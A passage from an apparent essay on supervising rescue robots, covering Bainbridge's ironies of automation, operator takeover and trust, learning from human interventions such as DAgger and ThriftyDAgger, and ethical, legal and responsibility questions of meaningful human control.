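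Even highly motivated people cannot watch a system effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge adds that the designer installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable overall.

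Finally, the operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, and so needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Bainbridge concludes that automation gives people a task that only someone already in control could do. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge's points about skill and building up a picture of the situation apply to robots almost unchanged, but how well her point about vigilance applies depends on the mission. The operator of a robot in a collapsed house has plenty to look at, and Bainbridge observes that operators who deal with frequent alarms stay in practice. Her argument about vigilance is strongest for a reliable robot on a long, uneventful job, such as inspecting kilometres of intact pipe. Nearly thirty years after her paper, *The ironies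 of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies she described persisted.

### What happens when the automation fails

Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules to give advice or decide, and they kept different amounts of control in different conditions. When the system failed, they had to decide by themselves, and lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. Participants who had worked with full automation still perceived the facts but understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because automation had led participants to receive information passively instead of thinking actively. If they were right, sending the operator more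 camera images would do little good.

Another experiment varied which part of the work the computer did. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, divided a simulated control task into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty people worked at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. While it worked, they performed best when the computer carried out the actions. After a failure, people recovered less well if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. Participants had higher situation awareness and lower workload when the computer selected the option.

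The two experiments together suggest that an operator can be aware of the situation without being ready to take over. In the first, people recovered slowly because they had lost track of the situation. In the second, they recovered badly after they had stopped carrying out the actions themselves, which fits Bainbridge's point about manual skill. An operator who follows the robot's every move on a good display may still lack the manual skill to control it.

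In the meta-analysis by Onnasch and her co-authors, more automation also worsened situation awareness and, less clearly, reduced workload. But the trade-off between routine performance and recovery was sharpest once the automation selected actions, which Endsley and Kaber found fairly harmless to automate. The difference may come from the tasks, so a designer should not assume that the same function should always be left to the person.

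Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the trade-off among professional nuclear operators either. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the common assumption that a medium degree of automation keeps people involved enough while still helping them, and finds mixed results in the few studies that had tested it systematically. Some of the evidence Bainbridge reviews also favours automation. In one study, pilots using an autopilot in an aircraft emergency reported more planning, probably because they no longer had to fly by hand while thinking. They reported less planning in bad environmental conditions, which the autopilot handled for them.

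Most of this evidence comes from simulators, and none of these experiments involved a robot in rubble, but it is good enough to show that an operator cannot rest until the robot signals for help and then perform at full strength. Variable autonomy, unlike a fixed level, lets the operator take over early. If the map shows a collapsed stairwell 30 metres ahead, the operator can start steering on the easy ground before it, and reach the stairwell already used to how the robot handles and familiar with the surroundings.

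### Too much trust and too little

How closely operators watch a robot depends on how much they trust it. If they trust it too much, they rely on abilities it does not have, and may look away while it drives towards a hole. Too little trust leads them to take over on ground it could cross alone, or to check everything it does. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. She also quotes an observation that people let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy. This habit is a concern for rescue teams because it takes up the operator's attention when they have the least to spare.

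Trust is calibrated if it matches what the robot can do. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that a team should manage trust throughout the mission instead of repairing it after a mistake. They divide trust into beliefs about a robot's capability, predictability and integrity, and note that the amount of trust a task requires also changes. An operator may trust a robot enough to let it map a corridor but not enough to let it drive past an injured person. The team can then try to raise the operator's trust, or lower the amount required by giving a person more control. If trust is too high, a robot or teammate can reduce it by warning the operator in time that the next task may exceed the robot's abilities.

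The most practical part of the proposal is a written concept of operations, which the team agrees before the mission. It sets out

- which tasks the robot may do alone, under supervision or only by teleoperation;
- the conditions under which the level of autonomy changes, with measurable thresholds if the software is to trigger the change;
- what the robot reports, including when it must signal uncertainty or a morally difficult situation;
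- which actions are permissible, and who is responsible for what.

In Webb and Hunt's examples, an unreliable drone flying near civilians should switch to a lower level of autonomy, while a slow rover that people trust may map an empty building by itself. These cases are easy because trust and stakes favor the same level of autonomy. A trusted robot near civilians is a harder case. Webb and Hunt argue that some situations require more trust than any robot can or should earn, so a person has to decide however well the robot has performed.

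If the team writes down the conditions for a takeover in advance, the operator knows where one is likely and can prepare for it, and nobody has to agree on the rules while the robot is in trouble. After the mission, the team can compare what happened with what it had agreed and find out whether the robot, a person or the plan was at fault. Teams that form in an emergency will have little time to write such conditions, so Webb and Hunt suggest standard approaches for each field, such as the emergency services.

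Their use of trust as a trigger is less convincing. If autonomy falls when trust is low, an operator who over-trusts a failing robot will leave its autonomy high, which is the most dangerous combination. The thresholds should depend first on evidence about the robot and on how serious a mistake would be. Trust is more useful for deciding whether to warn the operator.

Measuring trust during a mission is also difficult. Webb and Hunt treat frequent reliance and few interventions as possible signs of high trust, but this has the same weakness as Flip-Team's count of overrides. They also propose movement as a sign. In an experiment with 22 participants, each person worked with two ground robots in a space of about 200 square metres, and in one condition the researchers deliberately interrupted communication. Changes in trust correlated with how closely the person's movements were synchronised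 with those of the more heavily used robot. One participant said afterwards, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." The experiment examined only the movement measure, and the framework as a whole remains untested. The measure would not work for an operator in a control room, who shares no space with the robot.

Training before the mission is simpler. Webb and Hunt recommend explaining how the robot makes decisions and where it may fail. Their example is a user who imagines the robot as a loyal dog, when it runs a simple loop of observing, deciding and acting. That user may expect the robot to come and help when the radio fails.

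### Showing the robot's plan and its doubts

A display can support all three parts of situation awareness if it shows what the robot intends and how sure it is, as well as what its sensors record. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested this with people who directed several unmanned vehicles. A software agent recommended two plans for each mission, and its first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight. People made better decisions as the display added the agent's reasoning and then its uncertainty, and their workload and response time did not increase. However, the participants already had the choice in front of them, so the experiment did not test how well such a display prepares someone who has been doing something else.

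Bainbridge warns that operators will not watch even an excellent display if the automation almost never fails, and that both the automation and a display designed for normal operation can hide the beginnings of a fault. A robot with a slipping track, for example, may compensate with the other track, and its path on the map will look straight until it can no longer compensate. The display should therefore show unusual effort by the robot as well as unusual results.

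Bainbridge also argues that if a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must decide by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. A robot might, for example, choose a slightly longer route that it can explain in terms of visible landmarks.

### Regular practice

The best-supported remedy for poor monitoring is to give people some of the work back periodically. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people do two flight-simulation tasks by hand while watching an automated engine display for faults the automation missed. All groups detected few of these faults in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then ran the engine task by hand for ten minutes before the automation took over again, and afterwards they detected significantly more faults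 than those who had only watched the engine display.

Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. A very simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training for these faults has to concentrate on general strategies. She warns against making the computer fail artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

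Regular practice conflicts with the 2021 rule if "necessary" refers only to the task at hand. An operator who drives a competent robot across a flat yard is intervening unnecessarily, but without those few minutes of practice, the operator may be unable to free it from the rubble later. Practice should therefore count as necessary under the rule when a difficult takeover is likely. Because minutes matter during a search, the team should do most of this practice in exercises beforehand.

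### Warnings early enough to use

An early warning helps only if it leaves the operator enough time to understand the situation. In the simulator study *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. A remote operator may need longer, since a driver can at least look out of the window. The spread matters more than the average, because a robot that allows only for the typical operator will hand over too late for slower ones.

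The time an operator needs to take over limits how fast a robot may go, even if the robot could drive faster on its own. Suppose a robot can detect a drop 6 metres ahead and drives at 0.4 metres per second, so it reaches the edge 15 seconds after detecting it. If the operator needs 20 seconds to understand the situation and the signals take another 2, the response arrives 7 seconds too late. The robot would have to slow down to about 0.27 metres per second, detect the drop almost 9 metres away, or stop by itself.

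Warnings also become less useful when there are too many. Bainbridge notes that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators, and the failure monitors that Römer and colleagues tested flagged many successful runs. A warning that includes the likely problem, such as "left track slipping, may stop within a minute", is more useful than a general alert because the operator has something specific to check and doesn't have to work out what is wrong from scratch.

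### Stopping to gain time

If the robot can stop safely, the operator doesn't have to be ready within seconds. We can estimate the benefit with the help-request inequality. Suppose, as before, that the robot has a 0.85 chance of crossing the rubble alone, and that failure counts as a loss of 100 and asking for help as a loss of 5. An operator who takes over immediately, without knowing the situation, has only a 0.80 chance of success. The expected loss is then 20 + 5 = 25, compared with 15 if the robot carries on alone. If the robot instead stops for a minute while the operator looks around, the delay adds a loss of 2. If this raises the chance of success to 0.95, the expected loss falls to 5 + 5 + 2 = 12, so calling the operator is the best choice here, but only because the robot can wait.

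Bainbridge recommends an automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Where it is not, her advice depends on how fast the failure develops.

| Time available | Who should respond |
|---|---|
| Several minutes | The operator, after working out what is happening |
| Too short for analysis, long enough for a trained reaction | The operator, with responses practised often on a realistic simulator, and automation for any steps that do not fit into the time |
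| A few seconds, without warning | Reliable automation |

In the last case, if reliable automation is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says nobody should build the system. The same test can apply to a single mission. A team that cannot find an acceptable response to a sudden failure on the staircase can still send the robot to search the ground floor.

A robot cannot stop safely when standing still is dangerous or impossible. Bainbridge's example is an aircraft in flight, which somebody or something has to keep flying. A drone can hover while its operator thinks, but only until its battery runs low. A ground robot may be sliding on loose rubble, standing under a collapsing ceiling, or blocking an injured person's only way out. In such situations the robot needs a fallback it can carry out alone, such as backing along its own track or landing on a spot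 it has already checked. The team should compare how long the robot can hold out with how long its slowest operator needs to understand the situation. If the operator needs longer, the team cannot count human takeover as a safeguard.

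## Learning from interventions, and how learning changes the control a robot needs

When an operator frees the scouting robot from a heap of rubble by remote control, the recording shows in detail how to solve a problem the robot could not solve alone. Beyerer and colleagues therefore treat teleoperated interventions as demonstrations. They want the robot to log all the data from a mission and people to decide afterwards which data to train on, because some interventions fail or go badly.

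Such recordings are valuable because they come from situations where the robot needed help. A robot that learns from them should need less help on the next mission. But it will also behave somewhat differently from what its operator is used to, and it may have become worse at something else.

### Why copying the operator is not enough

The simplest way to use the recordings is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to give the command that the operator gave in the same situation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed this method's weakness with the video game Super Mario Bros. Their expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from some distance. A model that copied it often got stuck against an obstacle because no recording showed how to get out, and more recordings of good play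 did not help.

In an invented example, a robot chooses wrongly in 1 percent of familiar situations, but after its first mistake every situation is unfamiliar and every choice is wrong. It makes about 37 mistakes on average in 100 steps, and about 114 in 200 steps. If it could recover immediately from each mistake, it would average only 1 mistake in 100 steps and 2 in 200. Ross and colleagues note that with plain imitation, the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length.

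Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which works in rounds:

1. Train a model on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the model drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert give the right command for each of them.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new model on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

In a kart-racing game, a model trained to copy a human expert kept falling off the track no matter how many laps the expert recorded, because the laps were so similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

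DAgger has a much better mathematical guarantee than plain imitation only if the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. The racing game put the kart back on the track after every fall, but nobody will retrieve a robot that has driven into a lift shaft. Robots should therefore learn from their own mistakes mostly in exercises, where mistakes do little harm.

### Recording only the recoveries

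In DAgger, the expert either gives commands that the vehicle does not carry out, or shares control with a model that takes over at random moments. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that people do this badly because they steer by watching how the vehicle reacts. If it reacts only some of the time, the controls feel delayed and people may overcorrect.

In Kelly and colleagues' human-gated version, the model drives until the expert sees it getting into danger. The expert then takes over completely, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the recovery becomes new training data. They tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary obstacles. In simulation, the human-gated version learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds. They suspect this happened because the expert's commands got worse as the model drove more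 of the time.

Kelly and colleagues also recorded how uncertain the model was at each takeover, and used the later takeovers to set a threshold for distrusting it. So an intervention can improve the robot's competence analysis as well as its driving. But they warn that their method is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly recognise danger and react. That excludes an operator with a long signal delay, and probably one watching several robots.

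### Asking within a budget

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot decides when to ask for human help, so nobody has to watch it all the time. It asks when a situation is unfamiliar, which it detects when several models trained on different samples of the data predict different actions. It also asks when another model predicts a low chance of finishing the task, because a familiar situation, such as passing through a narrow gap, can still be risky.

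The operator sets a budget, such as 1 percent of all time steps. The software then sets each threshold so that 1 percent of the situations the robot has encountered so far lie above it. The table shows how often the trained robots succeeded without help.

| Training method | Threading a ring onto a peg (simulation) | Routing a cable around pegs (real robot) |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 24 of 100 | 0 of 15 |
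| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 10 of 15 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 12 of 15 |

The experiment gives good evidence for learning from interventions, but on the real robot the difference between 10 and 12 successes could be due to chance. When the robot could get help, both interactive methods succeeded in all 15 runs.

While learning the ring task, ThriftyDAgger needed fewer interventions per successful run than HG-DAgger (0.88 compared with 1.49), but the operator had to carry out more actions (43.6 compared with 20.3). Hoque and colleagues measure the operator's burden by adding the time spent switching to the time spent acting. By this measure, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if each switch takes at least as long as about 38 actions. The measure leaves out the effort of watching, which is the main drawback of HG-DAgger. When ten people each supervised three simulated robots, the robots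 completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, even though participants using ThriftyDAgger also played a memory game between requests.

Under a budget of this kind, the thresholds depend on the robot's own record, so a good robot and a poor one will request help in roughly the same share of situations. The number of requests therefore mainly reflects the budget and is poor evidence of a robot's competence.

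Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, instead assign penalties to the operator's time, with 1 for a demonstration and 5 for a failure, after which somebody has to recover the robot. Before each attempt, their software chooses between a demonstration by teleoperation and a controller that is still learning. They assume that the operator always succeeds, so letting the robot drive itself gives a lower average penalty if its chance of success is above 0.8.

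The software is designed to be optimistic, so it adds its uncertainty to the estimated chance of success. If the estimate is 0.70 and the uncertainty is 0.15, it uses 0.85 and lets the robot try. The robot gains experience this way, and a failure at a half-closed office door does little harm. In rubble, where one failure may end the mission, subtracting the uncertainty would be wiser.

In a test with a real robot that had to drive through such a door, this method had a total cost of 442 over 400 attempts, compared with 517 for giving all 142 demonstrations at the start. These totals imply 60 failures instead of 75, but Rigter and colleagues ran each method only once. In an easier simulated task, giving 130 demonstrations at the start did slightly better than choosing case by case, though a team would have to know in advance that 130 was the right number.

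### What recent robots achieve

Newer systems learn from both interventions and trial and error. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model this way in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*. The robot attempts a task, people record whether it succeeded, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second model learns from all the attempts to predict how far the robot is from success. The robot's own model then trains on both good and bad actions, with a label on those that brought success closer than expected. When the robot is in use, its model generates actions of the labelled kind.

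On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the amount of work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These results go far beyond the kart game, but success with an espresso machine that stays in place may not carry over to rubble that moves.

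Other recent results show reductions in how much operators need to intervene. *UniIntervene* (2026) tested five tasks on a real robot arm. Its average success was 8.6 percent higher than that of HiL-SERL, an earlier method that also uses human corrections, and it needed 57 percent less human intervention during training. *ARMADA* (2025) followed a system over three rounds, with further training in between. The system's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, an older system. However, ARMADA rewinds the robot's movements when something goes wrong, which gave it a higher starting rate and therefore more room for a reduction.

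None of these figures gives interventions per hour, the number a rescue team would need to decide how many robots one person can supervise. UniIntervene's rate, for example, is the share of steps under human control, so one long takeover can count as much as ten short ones. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes a more useful measurement. The robot repeats its task for an hour, and each time it exceeds a time limit or the operator aborts the run counts as an intervention. The time limit makes the count depend less on how closely the operator is watching.

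### Choosing what to learn from

*Q-OIL* (2026) provides evidence for Beyerer's caution about bad interventions. Eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised simulated robots in three tasks, and tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections, judged against a reference for the best action. Every participant also did worse in interventions than in full demonstrations, relative to the shortest solution. This fits the evidence on takeovers, since a person who enters mid-problem first has to work out what is going on.

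*ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, also assumes that interventions vary in quality. It cites earlier work in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover caused abrupt jumps in the robot's hand movements and worse behaviour afterwards. People selecting training data should therefore judge each part of an intervention separately. If the operator freed the robot only on the fourth attempt, for instance, the first three should not be used as training examples.

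Software can do some of the sorting of demonstrations. The controller that Rigter and colleagues trained copies a demonstrated action unless it estimates that the action is clearly worse than its own choice. When they made this filter strict, it threw out most of the demonstrations and slowed learning. An inexperienced robot's estimates are unreliable, so people should make the final decision about which demonstrations to use, at least in the early rounds.

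They should still keep the failures, because a failed rescue is a bad example to copy but can help train the model that predicts risk. This is a good reason to log everything and select data separately for each purpose. It may also help to generate more corrections from a few good ones. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes a system called IntervenGen that does this automatically from a small number of human corrections.

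The team also needs rules on when to intervene. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of interventions strongly affected how well robots learned. Under its written procedure, the operator completes the first three to five attempts, then lets the robot explore after severe errors until time runs out, and gives another full demonstration after five failures in a row. One person supervised all the training runs to keep them consistent. A rescue service works in shifts and can rarely let a robot fail five times, so it could follow such a procedure only in exercises.

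### Fewer interventions, for three possible reasons

Suppose a team trains a robot on rubble in three one-hour rounds. The operator takes over 12 times in the first round, 6 times in the second and 3 times in the third. In the first round, the robot tries 40 heaps and makes 12 mistakes, all of which the operator notices. The table gives three invented explanations for the third round.

| Third round | The robot improved | The operator paid less attention | The course was easier |
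|---|---|---|---|
| Heaps | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Mistakes | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Mistakes noticed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Interventions | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistakes per heap | 7.5% | 30% | 30% |

The intervention count is the same in all three cases, but the robot has learned something only in the first. The second case is the most dangerous, because the team may give the robot more autonomy when nobody is checking it properly. It also harms the robot's learning, because nobody corrects the nine unnoticed mistakes, and if the team assumes that driving without intervention was good driving, the robot will be trained to copy them.

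To tell the cases apart, the team can have the robot cross the same test course alone after every round. UniIntervene's success rates come from separate tests of this kind, with 20 runs per task after training. Twenty runs are enough to detect a large improvement but not to prove high reliability, since 20 successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 86 percent. A second person should also check some of the mission recordings for mistakes the operator missed.

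### What an update does to old evidence

Even when training improves a robot, people have tested and approved only the old version. A neural network uses many of the same internal settings for different skills, so training on rubble may alter settings the robot needs for stairs. The robot may then lose its ability to climb stairs, even though nobody changed the stair data.

DAgger offers some protection against forgetting because it trains each new model on all the data collected so far. A robot that learns from each new picture and then discards it lacks this protection. DAgger also finally selects the model that did best in validation, which may not be the newest. Both precautions are worth copying, although they protect only the skills that the stored data and the tests cover.

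An update also casts doubt on most of the evidence behind the robot's degree of autonomy. An operator's approval for opening doors applied to the old controller. A conformal cut-off was calculated from the old model's scores, and a failure monitor learned how widely the old model's planned movements normally spread. The operator's experience goes out of date too. An operator who has learned that the robot always slows down before a step may wait too long to intervene if the new version doesn't slow down.

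Operators find such changes hard to judge even afterwards. In his interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme, Beyerer says that learning is basically controllable when people prepare the data, but that nobody can predict how much, or in what direction, months of continuous learning on a long mission will change a robot.

Rigter and colleagues deal with outdated evidence by counting only the learned controller's results from the last 50 attempts. If other controllers made most of those attempts, fewer results remain and the estimate becomes appropriately less certain. The method assumes that the learned controller changes gradually, so the count should restart from zero after a large update.

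This makes updates time-consuming. By the earlier calculation, a robot needs 29 successes in a row on each skill to rule out a success rate below 90 percent. With five skills and three minutes per run, a full retest takes more than seven hours, even if every run succeeds. A team without that much time can first test the skills that could injure someone, and require approval for the others until they pass too.

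Testing one robot may not be enough to decide how much autonomy to give a whole fleet. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) records 9,834 attempts by 96 robots. Some of the robots succeeded in most of their attempts and others failed in most of theirs, so the fleet's average would be a poor guide to how much autonomy a particular robot should have.

### When to let the robot change

Freezing the model is the safest choice for a short mission. The operator works with the version that people tested, so an unexpected failure probably comes from the site rather than from recent training. However, a robot that gets stuck on wet insulation will keep getting stuck on it. Variable autonomy reduces this problem because the operator can take over on such ground without changing the model. The robot can also still add a blocked door to its map, since this does not alter its skills.

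Updating the model between missions gives people time to choose the data, retrain it and repeat the tests. The operator can also practise with the new version before relying on it. This is close to what Beyerer and colleagues recommend, and it should be the norm for rescue robots. Its main weakness is that the tests take place on a training site, so the robot should still begin its first hour at a real site with less autonomy than the test results would justify.

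Updating the robot's model during a mission makes sense mainly when the mission lasts for months, because the surroundings or the robot's hardware may change too much for the original model. The old version should stay in control while the new one computes what it would have done. But this comparison has the same weakness as plain imitation, because the new version is tested only in situations that the old one gets into. It may agree with the old version along a whole route and still fail after its own first mistake.

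The new version therefore also has to drive the robot, first on ground where it can recover from errors, and with supervision if the link allows it. It should gain autonomy one skill at a time, and only after passing tests set before the mission. The robot should keep the old version in storage and switch back to it if the new one fails a test. If the site has no safe place for these tests, the old version should stay in control.

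## Decisions that stay with people: ethics, law and responsibility

People may have to make a few of the decisions on a mission however skilled the robot is. The clearest example is choosing which injured person to rescue first. For most other decisions, if tests one day show that the robot decides better than its operator, that would be a good reason to leave them to the robot.

### Better at deciding, or entitled to decide

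A team can keep a decision with a person because the person decides better, or because the decision is that person's to make. The inequality for help requests accounts only for differences in skill, so the team needs a separate rule that forbids the robot from making the second kind of decision alone.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) reviews the debate on autonomous weapons, in which both grounds appear. Some critics object that robots cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants or judge whether force is proportionate, an objection that better robots could overcome. Others hold that it is wrong to let any machine control a person's life and death, however capable it becomes. Battaglia supports this second view by distinguishing a moral agent's autonomy from a machine's, which is only a capacity to operate.

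The 2021 framework does not cover weapons, but a robot also affects who lives when it carries one person out and leaves another behind. Requiring a human to make that decision may mean that fewer people survive. If the robot's choices would save eight people out of ten and a commander's only seven, it would be hard to justify the additional death by saying that a human had to choose.

However, these figures depend on everybody agreeing on what a good choice is. A commander may want to save as many people as possible, help the worst injured first or give priority to children, and these aims can favour different people. The robot's skill can't determine which aim is right, so people have to set it. But a person doesn't necessarily have to apply that aim in every case, which matters when the robot can't contact anybody.

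### The robot that cannot carry everyone

Beyerer and colleagues describe a rescue robot that finds several people in need of help and cannot carry them all. They want the robot to have a component that detects such a situation automatically. The robot must then inform mission command at once, and mission command uses recognised criteria to decide what the robot does next. The decision therefore goes to whoever leads the mission, who may not be the robot's operator.

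A further component should detect foreseeable legal problems. A robot that films an injured person may violate that person's rights, and one that breaks down a door damages someone's property. Many such questions are easier than triage because a commander can answer them for a whole class of cases, for instance by letting the robot break doors while it searches for survivors. Beyerer and colleagues suggest that certification could also examine insurance and liability before a mission.

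Recognising the triage dilemma is much harder than reporting it. The robot has to notice that several people need help and that it cannot take them all. If it sees only one of two people, it will carry that person out and report a success. It can also miss some ethical choices because its software treats them as route planning. For example, whether it searches the left or the right wing first may determine who survives.

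Suppose a robot makes 500 decisions in an hour, five of them ethically important. A detector that catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others raises about 29 alarms, of which four are justified. The command gets a call about every two minutes and still is not alerted to the fifth case. A missed dilemma is also harder to discover than a lack of skill, because an operator can see that a robot is stuck, but a robot that chooses between two people without detecting the dilemma keeps working.

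Beyerer and colleagues acknowledge that automatic detection needs thorough research. In 2026, Webb and Hunt still describe a robot passing such decisions to a person as an ideal. In their example, a robot must choose between watching a building, as its mission requires, and helping a civilian leave. They doubt that robots in high-risk environments could keep their goals in line with human values on their own, because interpreting those values is a human responsibility.

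A simpler approach is to define in advance the situations in which a person must take over. Abbink proposes this in TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone*, by analogy with an automated car that drives itself only on motorways. A rescue robot could report every person it finds and wait for permission before moving or leaving them. It would then have to recognise a person, which is much easier than recognising a dilemma. The command would probably get only a few unnecessary calls, since a robot meets few people in most collapsed buildings. This rule would not cover the choice between the two wings, so the command should set the search order itself.

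### When nobody can answer

Suppose the robot finds three injured people in a cellar without radio reception. Under the 2021 framework, the mission command should make ethical decisions, but the robot's autonomy should stay high when the channel is too poor for people to intervene usefully. Beyerer and colleagues do not say which principle takes precedence. If the second did, the robot would make an ethical decision that they want to keep with people.

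The robot could return to the last place with reception. If the trip takes three minutes each way and the command needs two minutes to decide, all three people wait eight minutes longer. That delay may be acceptable if their condition is stable, but not if the cellar is filling with smoke.

Alternatively, the command can give instructions before the robot loses contact. In the weapons debate, scholars disagree about whether this still counts as human control. Some demand that a person decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others think that commanders stay in control if they follow proper procedures before deploying the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control from a distance and ahead of time, but doubt that existing procedures are enough, because commanders may not understand what the machine will do. By the same reasoning, an instruction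 given at the cellar door keeps the decision with people only if the command knows how the robot will apply it.

Emergency services already have rules of this kind for human rescuers. START, a widely used triage method, sorts injured people by whether they can walk, how they breathe, how their blood circulates and whether they respond to simple commands. A robot would have to check all this through dust. It could follow "take the person nearest the exit" far more reliably, but that rule doesn't account for how badly anyone is hurt. The rules a robot can follow most reliably tend to leave out most of what a commander would consider.

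No instruction covers every surprise. A woman may ask the robot to take her child first, or two people may rank equally under the rule. The command may also have learned since the robot left that the fire is spreading. An instruction can include an expiry time and a fallback, but any fallback is also a choice about the people in the cellar, even if it leaves them all there. The command should therefore let a robot carry people out of a dead zone only if it has set a rule it is willing to defend to the families of those left behind. Without such a rule, the robot should search the cellar and come back to report.

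### Who stands at the top

Beyerer and colleagues use the term "higher authority" for whoever directs the robot. This authority defines the mission, bears the responsibility, and has ethical and sometimes legal competence. It also needs enough intelligence and skill to solve the robot's problems. They write that it could in principle be a machine more capable than the robot on site, and that there could be several tiers, with harder decisions passed upwards. But for now a person has to be at the top, because no machine is competent enough and no ethical and legal framework exists for using machines in this way.

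Both reasons could lapse. Machines may become competent, and legislators may write the missing framework, so the white paper does not claim that a machine must never hold this position. Responsibility is the hardest condition for a machine to meet. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, point out that an AI system cannot be held to account, although the people and organisations that build, use and profit from it can.

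A machine in a middle tier is easier to justify. Software at the base station could tell the robot which of two doors leads to the stairs and forward any question about injured people to the command. The detection problem would remain, because the software would have to recognise which questions are ethical, but it might have more computing power than the robot and reports from several robots.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

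A person in charge may still have little influence over what a robot does. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons and refers to the kind of control that keeps people morally responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions for it and insist that being present is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process but does not control it.

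Under the tracking condition, the system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. One example of a failure is a program that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well because most of the wolves stood in snow and it had learned to recognise the snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A triage robot could fail in the same way if the actors who played the badly injured in every exercise wore orange vests. To test for this, a team can change one fact at a time and check that the robot's report changes with the injury but not with the vest.

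A team can also satisfy the condition by simplifying the robot's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. A rescue team could restrict a robot that is poor at recognizing people to rooms that firefighters have already cleared.

Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers know that the robot misses people under blankets but consider the fire service responsible for its use. The commander accepts responsibility but believes that the robot finds everyone. Nobody meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes such a gap as a situation in which no moral agent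 is responsible.

Learning makes such gaps more likely, because a commander who understood last month's version may not understand the update. Meaningful human control also does not guarantee good decisions. A commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable robot for a reckless purpose can satisfy both conditions, and is then clearly to blame.

### Does variable autonomy provide this control?

Methnani and colleagues argue that designing a robot with variable autonomy makes it possible to find out later who was responsible for what, because designers have to specify which functions can be transferred, who may transfer them, and when and why. Designers also have to give the person who takes over enough information to act.

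Methnani and colleagues use Apple's credit card as their worked example. Customers complained that the card, which used a scoring system from Goldman Sachs, gave women lower credit limits than their husbands. The New York financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency and the handling of complaints. Apple's staff could not explain the decisions, and customers had to wait six months to appeal. Methnani and colleagues argue that clearly assigned roles would have enabled somebody to explain and correct a decision.

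The example supports Methnani and colleagues' point about responsibility better than their point about control, because a customer can appeal after the decision and someone left in a burning cellar cannot. Their argument also shows what a well-designed system needs, which not every system with variable autonomy has. The Birmingham switcher had precise rules for when control changed hands, but the rules did not determine who would be responsible for a collision. Methnani and colleagues also warn that the person may not respond to a request. Variable autonomy can therefore support meaningful human control but, contrary to their claim, does not ensure it.

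One can test whether it does so in a particular team. Verhagen (2024) proposes a method for human-robot firefighting teams that measures traceability from people's responses during and after simulated missions, then uses interviews to explore the reasons for the results. This would be a better basis for a fire service's decision than a diagram showing a person in charge.

### Blame without control

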